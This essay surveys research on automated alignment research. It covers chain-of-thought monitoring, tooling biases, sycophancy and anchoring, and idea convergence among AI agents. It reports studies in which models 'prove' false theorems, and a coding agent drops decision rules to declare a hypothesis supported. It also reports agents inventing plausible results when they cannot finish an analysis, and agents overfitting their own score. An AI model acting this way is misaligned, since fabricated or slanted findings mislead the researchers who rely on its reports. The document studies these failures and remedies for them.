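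Some newer designs feed vectors back into the model instead of words. Korbak and colleagues warn that such latent reasoning could remove the safety advantage of readable text. A monitor would have to examine the model's activations or translate the vectors into words. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) tested monitors on mathematics and question answering, and found that latent reasoning was not necessarily harder to monitor, with results depending on the task and the monitor. But these monitors need access to the model's internals, so work that outside researchers can do easily today could become difficult for them.

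Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that the current approach to AI will continue, and warns that many of its safety plans would no longer be appropriate after a paradigm shift. One reason it gives for this assumption is that the current approach has a first-mover advantage in expertise and investment. If so, the advantage that keeps today's AI designs in place also protects the alignment agendas built around them. But the paper defines the current approach broadly, as learning and search with growing computing power and data. Latent reasoning would fit this definition and could still undermine chain-of-thought monitoring.

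Behavioural audits and debate depend less on architecture, because they mainly use a model's answers. Conceptual research may not need a model at all. These agendas benefit less from today's tools and would be less affected if the tools stopped working.

### How automated researchers could strengthen the effect

An automated researcher has to choose experiments that fit its budget and run in its sandbox, the closed computing environment where it works. A method could therefore look scientifically weak only because it runs slowly on the available hardware. Suppose an agent tries a method whose main operation runs ten times slower than usual on its GPU. In a 30-minute run, the method gets about a tenth of the training that competing methods get. It scores badly, and other agents may drop it unless they check the logs.

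Code often runs much more slowly when it is moved between types of chip. *The Grand Illusion* (2023) reports that 44% of the functions tested from PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, failed partly or completely on TPUs. Of the functions transferred from GPUs to TPUs, 81.4% became more than ten times slower.

Models also favour certain software. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, gave eight models 525 Python tasks without saying which library to use. Each model used only 32 to 39 libraries across all the tasks, although more than 7,000 Python libraries had over 100,000 downloads. In up to 45% of cases, models used NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, when the reference solution didn't. For projects that needed high performance, they chose Python 58% of the time and never chose Rust, a faster language.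 The models often used different libraries and languages from the ones they recommended when asked.

The eight models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. The instructions required the models to use an external library, but other wordings gave similar results. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) describes later work with the same general finding, and a study in which models sometimes replaced the cloud service in existing code without being asked. An agent with this habit might rewrite an unusual method in a familiar form and change what the method tests.

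Models have a similar bias towards familiar hardware. *KForge* (2026) notes that they have seen far more code in CUDA, the programming system for Nvidia's GPUs, than code for newer platforms. None of these studies measured whether software habits affect an agent's choice of alignment agenda. The most likely effect is on the choice of method, since an agent told to study a model's internals can start at once with TransformerLens and a Gemma model, but would need extra work to study a model with a less familiar design.

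### Agents that write the missing software

Agents could also weaken the software part of the lottery by writing the missing code. The most direct evidence concerns kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a particular chip. A new model design often needs its own kernels to run fast. Moving a kernel to another chip usually takes more than line-by-line translation, because the best way to organise the calculation may change. The result is still easy to check, since the new kernel has to produce the right outputs and anyone can time it.

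*KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on writing kernels for 110 PyTorch operations on six hardware platforms. The agents wrote in Triton, a language intended to work across different chips, and had 30 minutes per operation to write, run and fix their code. The table compares Claude Code, a general coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, with AutoKernel, a specialised agent, running on GLM-5.0. A speed of 1 means that the agent's correct kernels were as fast on average as the existing versions.

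| Platform | Claude Code: correct | Claude Code: speed | AutoKernel: correct | AutoKernel: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 92% | 0.86 | 87% | 1.00 |
| Moore Threads | 93% | 0.80 | 56% | 1.01 |
| Hygon | 88% | 0.87 | 64% | 0.99 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 83% | 0.83 | 25% | 1.01 |
| Platform A (unnamed) | 89% | 0.18 | 53% | 0.82 |
| Platform B (unnamed) | 96% | 0.89 | 59% | 1.00 |

The underlying model probably explains much of the difference in accuracy. When Claude Code ran on GLM-5.0 instead, its accuracy also fell sharply, from 72% on Nvidia to 37% on Iluvatar CoreX. Another specialised agent, AKO4all, ran on Opus 4.6 and stayed at 80% or above on all six platforms. Testing the code mattered too, since Opus 4.6 got only 39% of the Nvidia kernels right with a single attempt and no feedback. Most of the agent results come from one run, so small differences mean little.

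Claude Code with Opus 4.6 still used 1.27 to 2.06 times as many tokens on the other five platforms as on Nvidia, and took 1.67 to 2 times as long. On Platform A it spent 18 hours on the 110 operations, compared with 9 on Nvidia. An agent with a fixed budget would therefore complete fewer experiments on an unfamiliar chip, even if it could eventually make the code work. Its slow kernels might be good enough to test a research idea on a small model, but a large training run would be impractical at 0.18 of normal speed.

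The evidence is weaker for unusual model designs. Zang and colleagues also tested 50 specialised operations from vLLM, a program for running language models efficiently, on Nvidia hardware. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 got 68% of these right. All four combinations of agent and model that the researchers compared failed on the same 13 operations, which included some forms of attention and mixture-of-experts operations. A new architecture is more likely to need operations like these than to need another version of a standard function. The benchmark also supplied a working reference for every operation, while someone with a new design must first write a correct version, even if it is slow.

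Alignment researchers could use agents in the same way to adapt interpretability libraries. Dumas's library includes tests that check whether it works with a new model, so an agent could tell when its adaptation had succeeded. Repeating existing analyses on other architectures would then take less work. Researchers would still have to work out what to look for in a state-space model in place of attention patterns, because that is a conceptual question and has no such test.

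When a promising agenda lacks only software, people can now fix that at reasonable cost, so neglecting it is becoming a third-degree error in Liebowitz and Margolis's sense. They would have to give agents time to build the tools before comparing scores, because an agent that tries to raise its score from the first hour has little reason to spend a day on infrastructure.

### Chips and access to frontier models

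Agents reduce hardware costs less than software costs. Hooker cited a 2019 estimate that a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop. Agents may speed up the design, but a manufacturer still has to build the chip and find enough buyers to justify the expense. Alignment researchers alone are unlikely to be a large enough market. A better kernel can make fuller use of an existing chip but can't add circuits to it.

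Some experiments also need a great deal of computing power even with good software. Barez and colleagues note that training cross-layer transcoders, networks that help trace a model's computation across its layers, can take thousands of GPU-hours for a model with 9 billion parameters. They consider such training intractable for frontier models. Agents could find a method that needs less computing power, but until they do, adding agents only increases competition for the same GPUs.

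The companies that own frontier models control access to them. An outside researcher with a thousand agents can't retrain a private model or inspect its activations without permission. Anthropic could use Claude Sonnet 5 to make training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 because it controlled both models. Automation may therefore widen the gap between the agendas that company researchers can pursue and those open to everyone else.

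The same companies choose the architectures that other alignment researchers will have to study. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers consider monitorability when they choose. A developer might consider whether to proceed with a design whose reasoning people can't monitor, and publicly explain its decision if it releases the model.

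## Anchoring and sycophancy in research done by people with AI

A researcher who develops ideas with an AI assistant can become more confident in a hypothesis without learning anything new about it. One cause is anchoring, in which an initial suggestion influences later judgements. This can happen even if nobody wants the suggestion to be right. Another cause is sycophancy, in which the assistant adjusts its answers to fit what the user seems to believe or want.

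### How a hypothesis gains support in conversation

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model flatters people because its raters rewarded flattery, and asks an assistant to help develop the idea.

1. The researcher states the hypothesis. Anchoring enters here, because the assistant's answer will probably centre on raters even if the assistant has no tendency to please.
2. The assistant elaborates. It explains how raters might come to reward flattery and lists papers that fit. Sycophancy enters if it also plays down contrary evidence because the researcher seems attached to the idea.
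3. The researcher reads the elaboration as support, although the assistant could have written much the same thing if the hypothesis were false. The researcher's own judgement is now anchored too.
4. The researcher asks which raters reward flattery most. This narrower prompt takes the hypothesis for granted, so the answer is unlikely to mention other causes.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) showed that this loop can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly from the evidence. The person's only mistake is assuming that the assistant chose its examples independently of the hypothesis.

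For example, suppose a researcher gives hypothesis A a 70% chance and hypothesis B a 30% chance, and a certain result appears 80% of the time if A is true and 20% of the time if B is true. If the assistant picks examples to fit A, about four in five will show this result. After four examples that show it and one that doesn't, the researcher's confidence in A rises from 70% to over 99%, even if B is true. A researcher who started by stating B would become similarly certain of B. If 70% of researchers state A and 30% state B, their average confidence in A stays at about 70%, so the group has learned nothing about which hypothesis is true.

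Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they told a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 their guess and how confident they were. Between rounds, the chatbot gave them a new example.

Of the people who received random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used the chatbot with its default behaviour. Confidence rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale in the default group and fell by 56.8 points in the random group. Most of the random group were still wrong, so lower confidence was usually appropriate. When the experimenters told the chatbot to validate people enthusiastically, 11.8% found the rule, which suggests that the chatbot's choice of examples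 did more harm than its praise did.

The participants couldn't test sequences of their own, whereas an alignment researcher can run an experiment the assistant didn't suggest. More people in the random group also left before giving a final confidence rating. The study can't separate sycophancy from anchoring, since the chatbot may have treated a stated guess as a request for matching examples.

Agreement from an AI can also inflate people's opinion of themselves. Batista and Griffiths cite experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which brief conversations with sycophantic AI made people more certain of their views and more likely to rate themselves as intelligent. In *Doom Researching*, Adhikari (2026) proposes that fluent answers increase people's sense of understanding faster than their knowledge, but offers no data.

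### Why training on approval encourages agreement

Preference training can produce sycophancy when raters hold mistaken beliefs, because a rater may prefer the answer that agrees with the mistake. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported that matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answers people found more helpful in Anthropic's preference data. People also tended to prefer truthful answers, so the training rewarded both truthfulness and agreement.

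A later paper, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (November 2026), supports a narrower version of this explanation. It examined three preference datasets and accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The pressure to agree also varied with the subject and the dataset, so an assistant could pass a general test of sycophancy and still defer too much on research questions.

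Users may also keep rewarding sycophancy because they like it. According to *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed personal conflicts with sycophantic models trusted those models more and became more convinced that they were in the right.

### False theorems and slanted data analysis

Mathematics offers a clear test of sycophancy, because an assistant should not claim to prove a false statement. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) used a language model to turn 504 competition problems into plausible but false theorems, which an expert then checked. Of the ten models they tested, GPT-5 did best but still "proved" 29% of the false theorems, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst at 70%. On the problems that required full proofs, GPT-5 accepted 21.5% of the false versions when it could solve the original and 47.7% when it couldn't.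 The higher figure may be more relevant to research, where nobody yet knows the answer.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar test made from the abstracts of recent research papers. GPT-5.5 claimed to prove 28% of the false statements, GPT-5.4 62%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. Claude Opus 4.6, the model that ran Anthropic's April agents, claimed to prove over 95%. These tests can't fully separate deference from weak mathematics, because a model that tries to prove a false statement may just have missed the error.

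In data analysis, a user's opinion can matter less than an explicit request. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They ran each agent 20 times on data that 73 human teams had already analysed. The agents changed their methods when the prompt gave them an anti-immigration researcher's views, but their overall estimates and conclusions stayed the same. Human analysts with such views had shifted their estimates.

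An instruction to seek findings that supported the hypothesis had a much larger effect on one agent, Claude Code. Its estimates barely changed, but the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. It did this mostly by leaving out the rule for drawing a conclusion from the estimates, such as requiring four of six to be negative and statistically significant. A reviewer who compared only the estimates would have missed the change in conclusions.

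*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) found a similar problem in a different task. Prompts that nudged agents towards confirming a result left their overall accuracy unchanged or improved it. But with these prompts, agents that couldn't complete an analysis no longer said so, and instead used numbers from the published paper to invent plausible results.

In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) varied both the instructions and the correct answer. They gave a language model summaries of four invented studies. One study found a real effect, and another found an apparent effect that was due to the length of the responses. The other two found no effect, one with enough data to be informative and one with too little. The model interpreted each study 30 times under each of four instructions. The table gives the share of reports whose main conclusion was wrong,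 according to an AI judge that knew the correct interpretation.

| Study | Neutral | Asked to be honest | Told to find only faults | Told to seek significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine effect | 0% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| Misleading effect | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Informative null result | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Too little data | 3% | 13% | 70% | 100% |

Simple sycophancy doesn't explain all of these errors. When the model had to look for significance in the study with too little data, it usually declined to claim an effect, but it wrongly concluded with confidence that there was none, which the data couldn't show. The instruction to find only faults also required the model to ignore favourable interpretations, so some of the wrong conclusions came from following that instruction.

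How a researcher justifies a request can also matter. Balani and Panda describe an experiment by Asher and colleagues in which coding agents refused to produce significant results on demand and called it misconduct. But when the prompt presented the same task as a way to report uncertainty, the agents tried one statistical model after another.

### Experiments on anchoring

Psychologists usually test anchoring with numbers. Before asking for an estimate, they may ask whether the quantity is above or below some figure, or show people an unrelated number. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) applied both designs to language models. The effect appeared mainly in the models' early layers. None of the remedies tested removed it, although letting the model reason helped most.

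*Anchors in the Machine* (2025) measured how an anchor changed the probabilities that six open models gave to possible answers. The study included less familiar questions, so that models couldn't rely as much on memorised examples from psychology. Most shifts were towards the anchor, but their size varied substantially between models.

A number is much simpler than a research hypothesis, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about alignment research. The evidence from automated researchers is more direct but mixed. April's agents persisted with poor ready-made ideas, while August's agents did about equally well whether or not they were anchored to a human idea. However, August's agents received frequent scores that showed when another method was better, which a researcher discussing a conceptual question with an assistant does not get.

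### Feedback between many users and one model

If an AI system learns from its users as well as advising them, the loop can spread beyond one conversation. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models one AI system and N − 1 people who are all trying to estimate the same quantity. At each step, every person takes a noisy measurement and combines it with the AI's latest estimate. The AI then updates its estimate from theirs. Each estimate is weighted by its claimed precision times the recipient's trust in the source. The AI's trust in each person is λ₁, and each person's trust in the AI is λ₂.

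The problem is double counting. A person's measurement influences the AI's estimate, and when that estimate comes back, the person treats it as independent evidence. Each round trip multiplies the weight of the old evidence by:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this number is greater than 1, the weight of old evidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add weight at a steady rate. Early errors therefore persist, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. If the number is 1 or less, the group eventually reaches the truth. With 100 people and one AI system, lock-in occurs even when the people's trust in the AI and its trust in them are both just above 0.1.

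The theorem guarantees that the group misses the exact answer, but doesn't give the size of the error. If many people take good measurements early on, the error could be too small to matter. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows, and that fact-checking or AI abilities that don't come from human data could counteract the loop.

They then simulated the process with 100 agents and a central authority, all running on GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents started with varied opinions on four controversial topics from a Reddit forum and repeatedly consulted the authority, which could see all their opinions. On every topic, their opinions converged near one end of the range. But the agents received no new evidence, so the simulation didn't test whether evidence could have changed their opinions.

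For real-world evidence, Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT models. They measured the diversity of the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Diversity fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. It also turned downwards when new versions of the models replaced old ones, as the hypothesis predicts. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six of their measures suggested that new versions reduced diversity, but only two results were statistically significant.

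Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence, because something else may have changed at the same time as the versions. They suggest that science could lock in the biases of language models if both authors and reviewers use the models, but they didn't test this. Feedback in alignment research would be slower than in their model if a researcher's ideas reach an assistant only when its developer trains the next version.

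### What reduces the effect

Neutral wording is the easiest remedy, and asking for honesty does not replace it. In Balani and Panda's experiment, one of 120 reports reached a wrong conclusion when the prompt was neutral, compared with four of 120 when it asked for complete honesty.

A researcher can also hide the hypothesis from the AI, for instance by asking what could cause a model to flatter people instead of how raters caused it. Batista and Griffiths didn't test this directly, but their random examples had the same advantage of not depending on the participant's guess. Nearly five times as many people found the rule with these examples as with the default chatbot.

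Petrov and colleagues asked models to check that a problem was valid before solving it. This reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of false proofs by 34 percentage points. But much of the improvement across models came from answers in which the model corrected the theorem without saying so and proved the new version. A researcher who received such an answer might never learn that the original hypothesis was wrong.

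Having a model criticise its own work helps only modestly. Petrov and colleagues had two Qwen models generate four answers to each problem and choose the best. This reduced the rate of false proofs by 5 to 9 percentage points, but the models often chose a false proof when a better answer was available. Repeatedly checking and revising one answer reduced the rate by 8 to 13 points.

A separate critic could avoid some of these shared mistakes, but its instructions matter. Balani and Panda's fault-finding prompt made a model reject a genuine effect 97% of the time. A critic that always objects is no more informative than a sycophantic assistant, so it would be better to give the critic the data and neutral instructions, without revealing which conclusion the researcher prefers. Criticism also helps only if the researcher acts on it, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied mostly failed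 to do so.

Training against sycophancy can cause the opposite error. *Euston* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to tell true mathematical statements from false ones. Before training, the model rejected about 38% of each. Afterwards, it rejected 79% of the false statements but also 51.5% of the true ones. The model got better at telling them apart, but a researcher who relied on it would discard about half of their correct ideas.

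*Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes a statistical check for data analysis. A researcher reruns the agent on many smaller samples of the data and records how often it chooses an analysis because the result looks favourable. The researcher then uses this rate to detect selective reporting and correct the final statistics. An agent's own caution can't provide the same guarantee. A simpler remedy for the problem that Alizadeh and colleagues found would be to fix the decision rule in advance and have a program apply it.

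### Better models and agents that work alone

People who expect the problem to fade can point out that AI companies can measure sycophancy and train against it. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers have already reduced it in small models. The rate of false proofs also fell from 62% for GPT-5.4 to 28% for GPT-5.5. But other developers' models did much worse on the same test, and a wrong proof is easier to identify than bad advice about which alignment agenda to pursue.

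Agents that work alone have no user to please during a run, which should reduce the sycophancy that comes from conversation, but they can still defer to their own earlier work. Petrov and colleagues asked models to invent a theorem, secretly replaced it with a false one, and then asked for a proof. Models were up to 15.6 percentage points more likely to "prove" a false theorem when they appeared to have written it themselves. The setup was artificial, but an automated researcher does something similar when it proposes a hypothesis and then tests it.

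An agent working without a user may still favour conclusions that reviewers would like if human approval shaped how it writes and argues during training. The people who write its briefing can also influence it much as a user would, by describing a hypothesis as promising or asking for evidence that a method works. Developers could check for this influence by giving several agents the same data with briefings that favour opposite conclusions, then comparing their reports.

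## Why many AI researchers can produce few distinct ideas

Asking several agents the same question is a useful check only if they can disagree. A company can run a thousand copies of a model at once, but the copies may keep proposing the same few methods and making the same mistakes. This happened on a small scale in April, when the agents on Anthropic's undirected team drifted towards self-training.

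### Why agents converge

Copies of a model have the same weights and training data, so they draw on the same knowledge and most readily produce the same ideas. Human researchers have read different papers and worked on different projects, so their knowledge differs. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Deng, Brucks and Toubia that identifies the lack of such differences as one barrier to varied ideas from language models.

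Models also propose likely ideas far more often than unusual ones, so adding agents mostly adds repeats. Suppose a model proposes self-training 60% of the time and some unusual method once in 10,000 proposals. If a thousand agents working separately each make one proposal, about 600 will propose self-training, and there is only about a 10% chance that any of them will propose the unusual method.

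Agents that share a forum can converge further, because a reported success gives them all the same starting point. An agent working alone has a milder version of this problem, because it reads its own earlier output and tends to continue with similar ideas.

Selection by a single score narrows the search further. If small changes to the learning rate reliably raise the score a little, a hill-climbing agent will keep making them. A direction that needs several steps to raise the score will look like a failure after the first.

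### How researchers measure diversity

One way to measure the diversity of ideas is to sort them into categories and calculate the Shannon entropy, as Wen and colleagues did. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy in bits gives an effective number of categories, so an entropy of 1.5 bits is equivalent to about 2.8 equally common categories. The result depends on how fine the categories are.

Another approach uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 when the texts mean nearly the same thing, so researchers can count any pair above a chosen threshold as duplicates. Xu and colleagues had Claude Haiku propose one research direction for each of 24 AI researchers, based on their biographies and publication titles. With a threshold of 0.8, the 24 proposals contained 22 distinct ideas. Both duplicated ideas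 were about measuring uncertainty in clinical image analysis.

That repetition is mild, but each researcher had a different profile and received only one idea. In 2024, Si and colleagues had already found limited diversity among a model's research ideas.

The Vendi Score combines the pairwise similarities between items into an effective number of distinct items. It is 1 if all the items are identical, and equals the number of items if they have nothing in common. Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, asked three models for solutions to research problems, mainly in biomedicine. When they simply asked for solutions, 150 answers to a problem had an average Vendi Score of only 5.8.

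The models may have had more than six ideas. Answers to the same question share a subject and vocabulary, which makes them similar even if they propose different things. If 150 solutions were all different but every pair had a similarity of 0.7, their Vendi Score would be about 8. The score is therefore better for comparing two ways of generating ideas than for counting ideas.

### Similar answers from different models

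The best-known evidence of convergence across models comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, repeating each request 50 times per model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

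Jiang and colleagues don't know why different models produce similar outputs. They suggest that developers may use overlapping training data, or that some models may have been trained on text generated by other models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues compared the figures with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2, although they describe this as a reference for the scale and not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of the original tests. Some convergence therefore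 remains, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

Neither study has a human baseline. When 15 newer models wrote metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river, but people have made that comparison since antiquity and might make it nearly as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but stopped because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

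### Conversations that narrow over time

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* that discussion between agents didn't reliably generate new ideas. They had three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds without a set topic, and repeated this three times with each of five models. The agents kept using new words, but the meaning of what they said soon stopped moving away from where it began. The second half of a conversation was on average only 0.19 from its first ten rounds, on a scale where 0 means identical. Human discussions on Reddit, matched for topic and length, moved 0.14 further than the models' conversations.

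The researchers tried 13 kinds of intervention, and none reliably restored diversity. One was raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common. Going from the lowest temperature to the highest, one model used 36 times as many distinct words, but the distance its conversations travelled fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Training a model to be diverse made separate conversations less alike, but only because each became different nonsense.

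A single model talking to itself also levelled off, so communication between agents can't be the only cause. Reducing sycophancy didn't help. Kong and colleagues suspect that the models increasingly copy patterns from earlier in the conversation. In a small Llama model, they found that the components that retrieve and repeat earlier sequences became more active as the conversation went on.

These agents had no problem to solve and received no new information, whereas an automated researcher sees experimental results that can contradict its ideas. Most interventions also had only three runs per model, so the study could have missed modest improvements.

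### Research loops that repeat the same kind of change

Experimental results don't necessarily prevent the narrowing. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that edit a training program, run it for up to five minutes and keep the edit if a score improves. The agents ran mainly on Claude Opus 4.7 and worked on four tasks, including training a small language model from scratch and teaching another to solve mathematics problems.

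Over 500 rounds, the text of the agents' code edits stayed as varied as ever, but the edits served fewer purposes. When the researchers grouped the edits by purpose, they found that the number of active categories had fallen by 50% to 70%. On a task that trained a model to follow instructions, the effective number of categories fell from about 5.8 after 30 rounds to 3.3 after 300. In a run of 1,000 rounds, the range of purposes narrowed further.

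By round 300, the agents' own score had improved 2.0 to 2.6 times as much as their performance on separate benchmarks, so much of the apparent progress was specific to that score. This suggests that the agents hadn't simply narrowed to the methods that work best, which could have been harmless. It doesn't prove that narrowing caused the overfitting, since optimising one score for a long time could produce both, but He and colleagues also tested remedies that help to separate the two.

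### Scientists who use AI tools

A similar pattern may exist among human scientists. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao et al., 2024, accepted by *Nature*) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But the collective focus of science narrowed, as AI-assisted work moved towards areas with the most data. Hao and colleagues conclude that AI tools appear to automate established fields more than they open new ones.

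This evidence is correlational because scientists chose whether to use AI. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may be more likely to adopt new tools and would probably have published more anyway. AI is most useful in areas with plenty of data, and that data could have attracted both AI use and additional researchers. The scientists in the study used AI as a tool, and a team of agents choosing its own methods could narrow its focus more or less than they did.

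### Evidence that the effect is small or absent

When people create things with AI, the average loss of diversity is small. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, reports an effect of about a third of a standard deviation. If the measurements follow bell curves, a randomly chosen AI-assisted result would be more homogeneous than an unassisted one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

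AI may make ideas more alike in research than in other work. According to Adhikari, the effect was stronger in tasks that tightly constrained people's ideas than in open-ended ones, and finding a method for a specified problem is fairly constrained. People who work with AI also add their own ideas, which are missing when agents work alone. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared people's product ideas with those of GPT-3 and GPT-4. The models' ideas were more alike in every comparison, by 0.38 to 5.5 standard deviations.

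The strongest counter-evidence comes from agents doing actual research. In their immigration study, Alizadeh and colleagues also compared how agents and human teams designed their analyses. Twenty runs of Codex produced 359 statistical models, about as many as 20 human teams, and matched the humans' diversity of methods. Twenty runs of Claude Code produced 1,058 models. No agent's model was identical to any human's.

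The two agents also tended to use different methods. Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95% of runs and almost never used logistic regression, which suits yes-or-no outcomes. Claude Code used each method in 70% of runs. It also tried a measure of changes in immigration in 60% of runs, while only 10% of the human teams did. Despite this variety, the agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones.

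Several features of the task may have made the agents' analyses differ. Each run was independent, with no forum, no memory of earlier runs and no score to improve. There were also many reasonable ways to define the outcome, choose countries and control for other factors, so an agent could produce dozens of different analyses without a new idea about immigration.

The two agents also showed signs of shared habits. When combining several survey questions into one measure of support for social policy, both departed from human practice in the same direction. Alizadeh and colleagues suspect that the agents chose a more uniform set of survey questions than the human teams did. The study shows that agents can vary their methods widely within a given research question, but the agents didn't choose that question themselves.

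### The effective number of independent researchers

Even agents that use different methods can make correlated errors, for instance because they all trust the same flawed benchmark. A standard statistical formula measures how much harm this correlation does.

Suppose n researchers each estimate the same quantity, such as how often a model deceives its users, and someone averages their answers. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two researchers have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average is:

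σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If m researchers made independent errors, the variance of their average would be σ² / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent researchers who would be equally accurate:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 agents and a correlation ρ of 0.1, the effective number is 1,000 / 100.9, or about 10. It can't exceed 1/ρ, however many agents there are.

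| Agents | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 3.3 |

At a correlation of 0.1, going from 100 agents to a million adds the equivalent of less than one independent researcher. Halving the correlation to 0.05 would give 1,000 agents the accuracy of about 20 independent researchers instead of 10.

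The formula assumes equally accurate agents, the same correlation between every pair, and a simple average. Real agents would form clusters, because copies of one model probably share more errors with each other than with a different model. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 between copies of the same model and 0.05 between different models. A thousand copies of one model would be equivalent to 3.3 independent researchers, while 200 copies of each of five models would be equivalent to about 10. These correlations are illustrative, as nobody has measured ρ for automated alignment research.

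The formula applies to judging a result, not to searching for an idea. If a thousand agents look for a better training method and a reliable test can identify the best one, a single success is enough and nobody needs to average the attempts. Correlated agents still waste effort by trying the same things, but the formula doesn't measure that waste. The formula matters most for fuzzy tasks, where people might treat agreement among agents as evidence.

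### What restored diversity in tests

There is clearer evidence that personas change models' wording than that they change models' ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on twelve topics, with and without an instruction to act as a poet known for startling images. The persona nearly tripled one embedding measure of diversity, from 44 to 120. The most common idea also fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been due to chance. Distinct personas didn't reliably make Kong and colleagues' agents more diverse either.

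Using different models has had mixed results. It didn't reliably broaden the conversations Kong and colleagues studied, and the similarities Jiang and colleagues measured suggest that models from different companies often produce much the same ideas. But Codex and Claude Code clearly differed in the statistical methods they tended to use. Mixing models may therefore add more variety to how agents carry out research than to the ideas they start from.

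The evidence that less communication would help is mostly indirect. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 study (led by a different Chen from the Anthropic one) which found that the way agents interacted could make them converge too early. But Kong and colleagues' single models levelled off without communicating with other agents. Communication can also help, as the agents' forum may have in Anthropic's August study.

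Analogies worked much better. Shen and colleagues had a model describe the objects in a research problem and the relationships between them, find a problem in another field with similar relationships, and look for solutions there. For example, locating the source of an electrical signal in the brain resembles locating an earthquake, because in both cases sensors on the outside record waves that have passed through uneven material. The model then suggested adapting a method from seismology.

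Having the models construct an analogy before searching other fields raised the average Vendi Score, a measure of diversity, for 150 solutions from 5.8 to about 16. Searching other fields without an analogy raised it only to 8.3. Human judges found a solution based on an analogy more novel than one from the simpler search 78% of the time, and considered the analogy-based solutions reasonable 67% of the time. The researchers also implemented some of these solutions on four biomedical problems and reported improvements over established methods. They didn't test the procedure on alignment problems, but it needs no special data or training, so alignment researchers could easily try it.

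People can also penalise repetition when they choose among ideas. Xu and colleagues generated several directions for each of 95 AI researchers, then selected one per person, penalising any that resembled a direction already chosen for someone else. The average similarity between a direction and its nearest neighbour fell from 0.66 to 0.61. A language model rated the directions as suiting their recipients almost exactly as well as before, though its ratings may not reflect differences that the researchers would notice.

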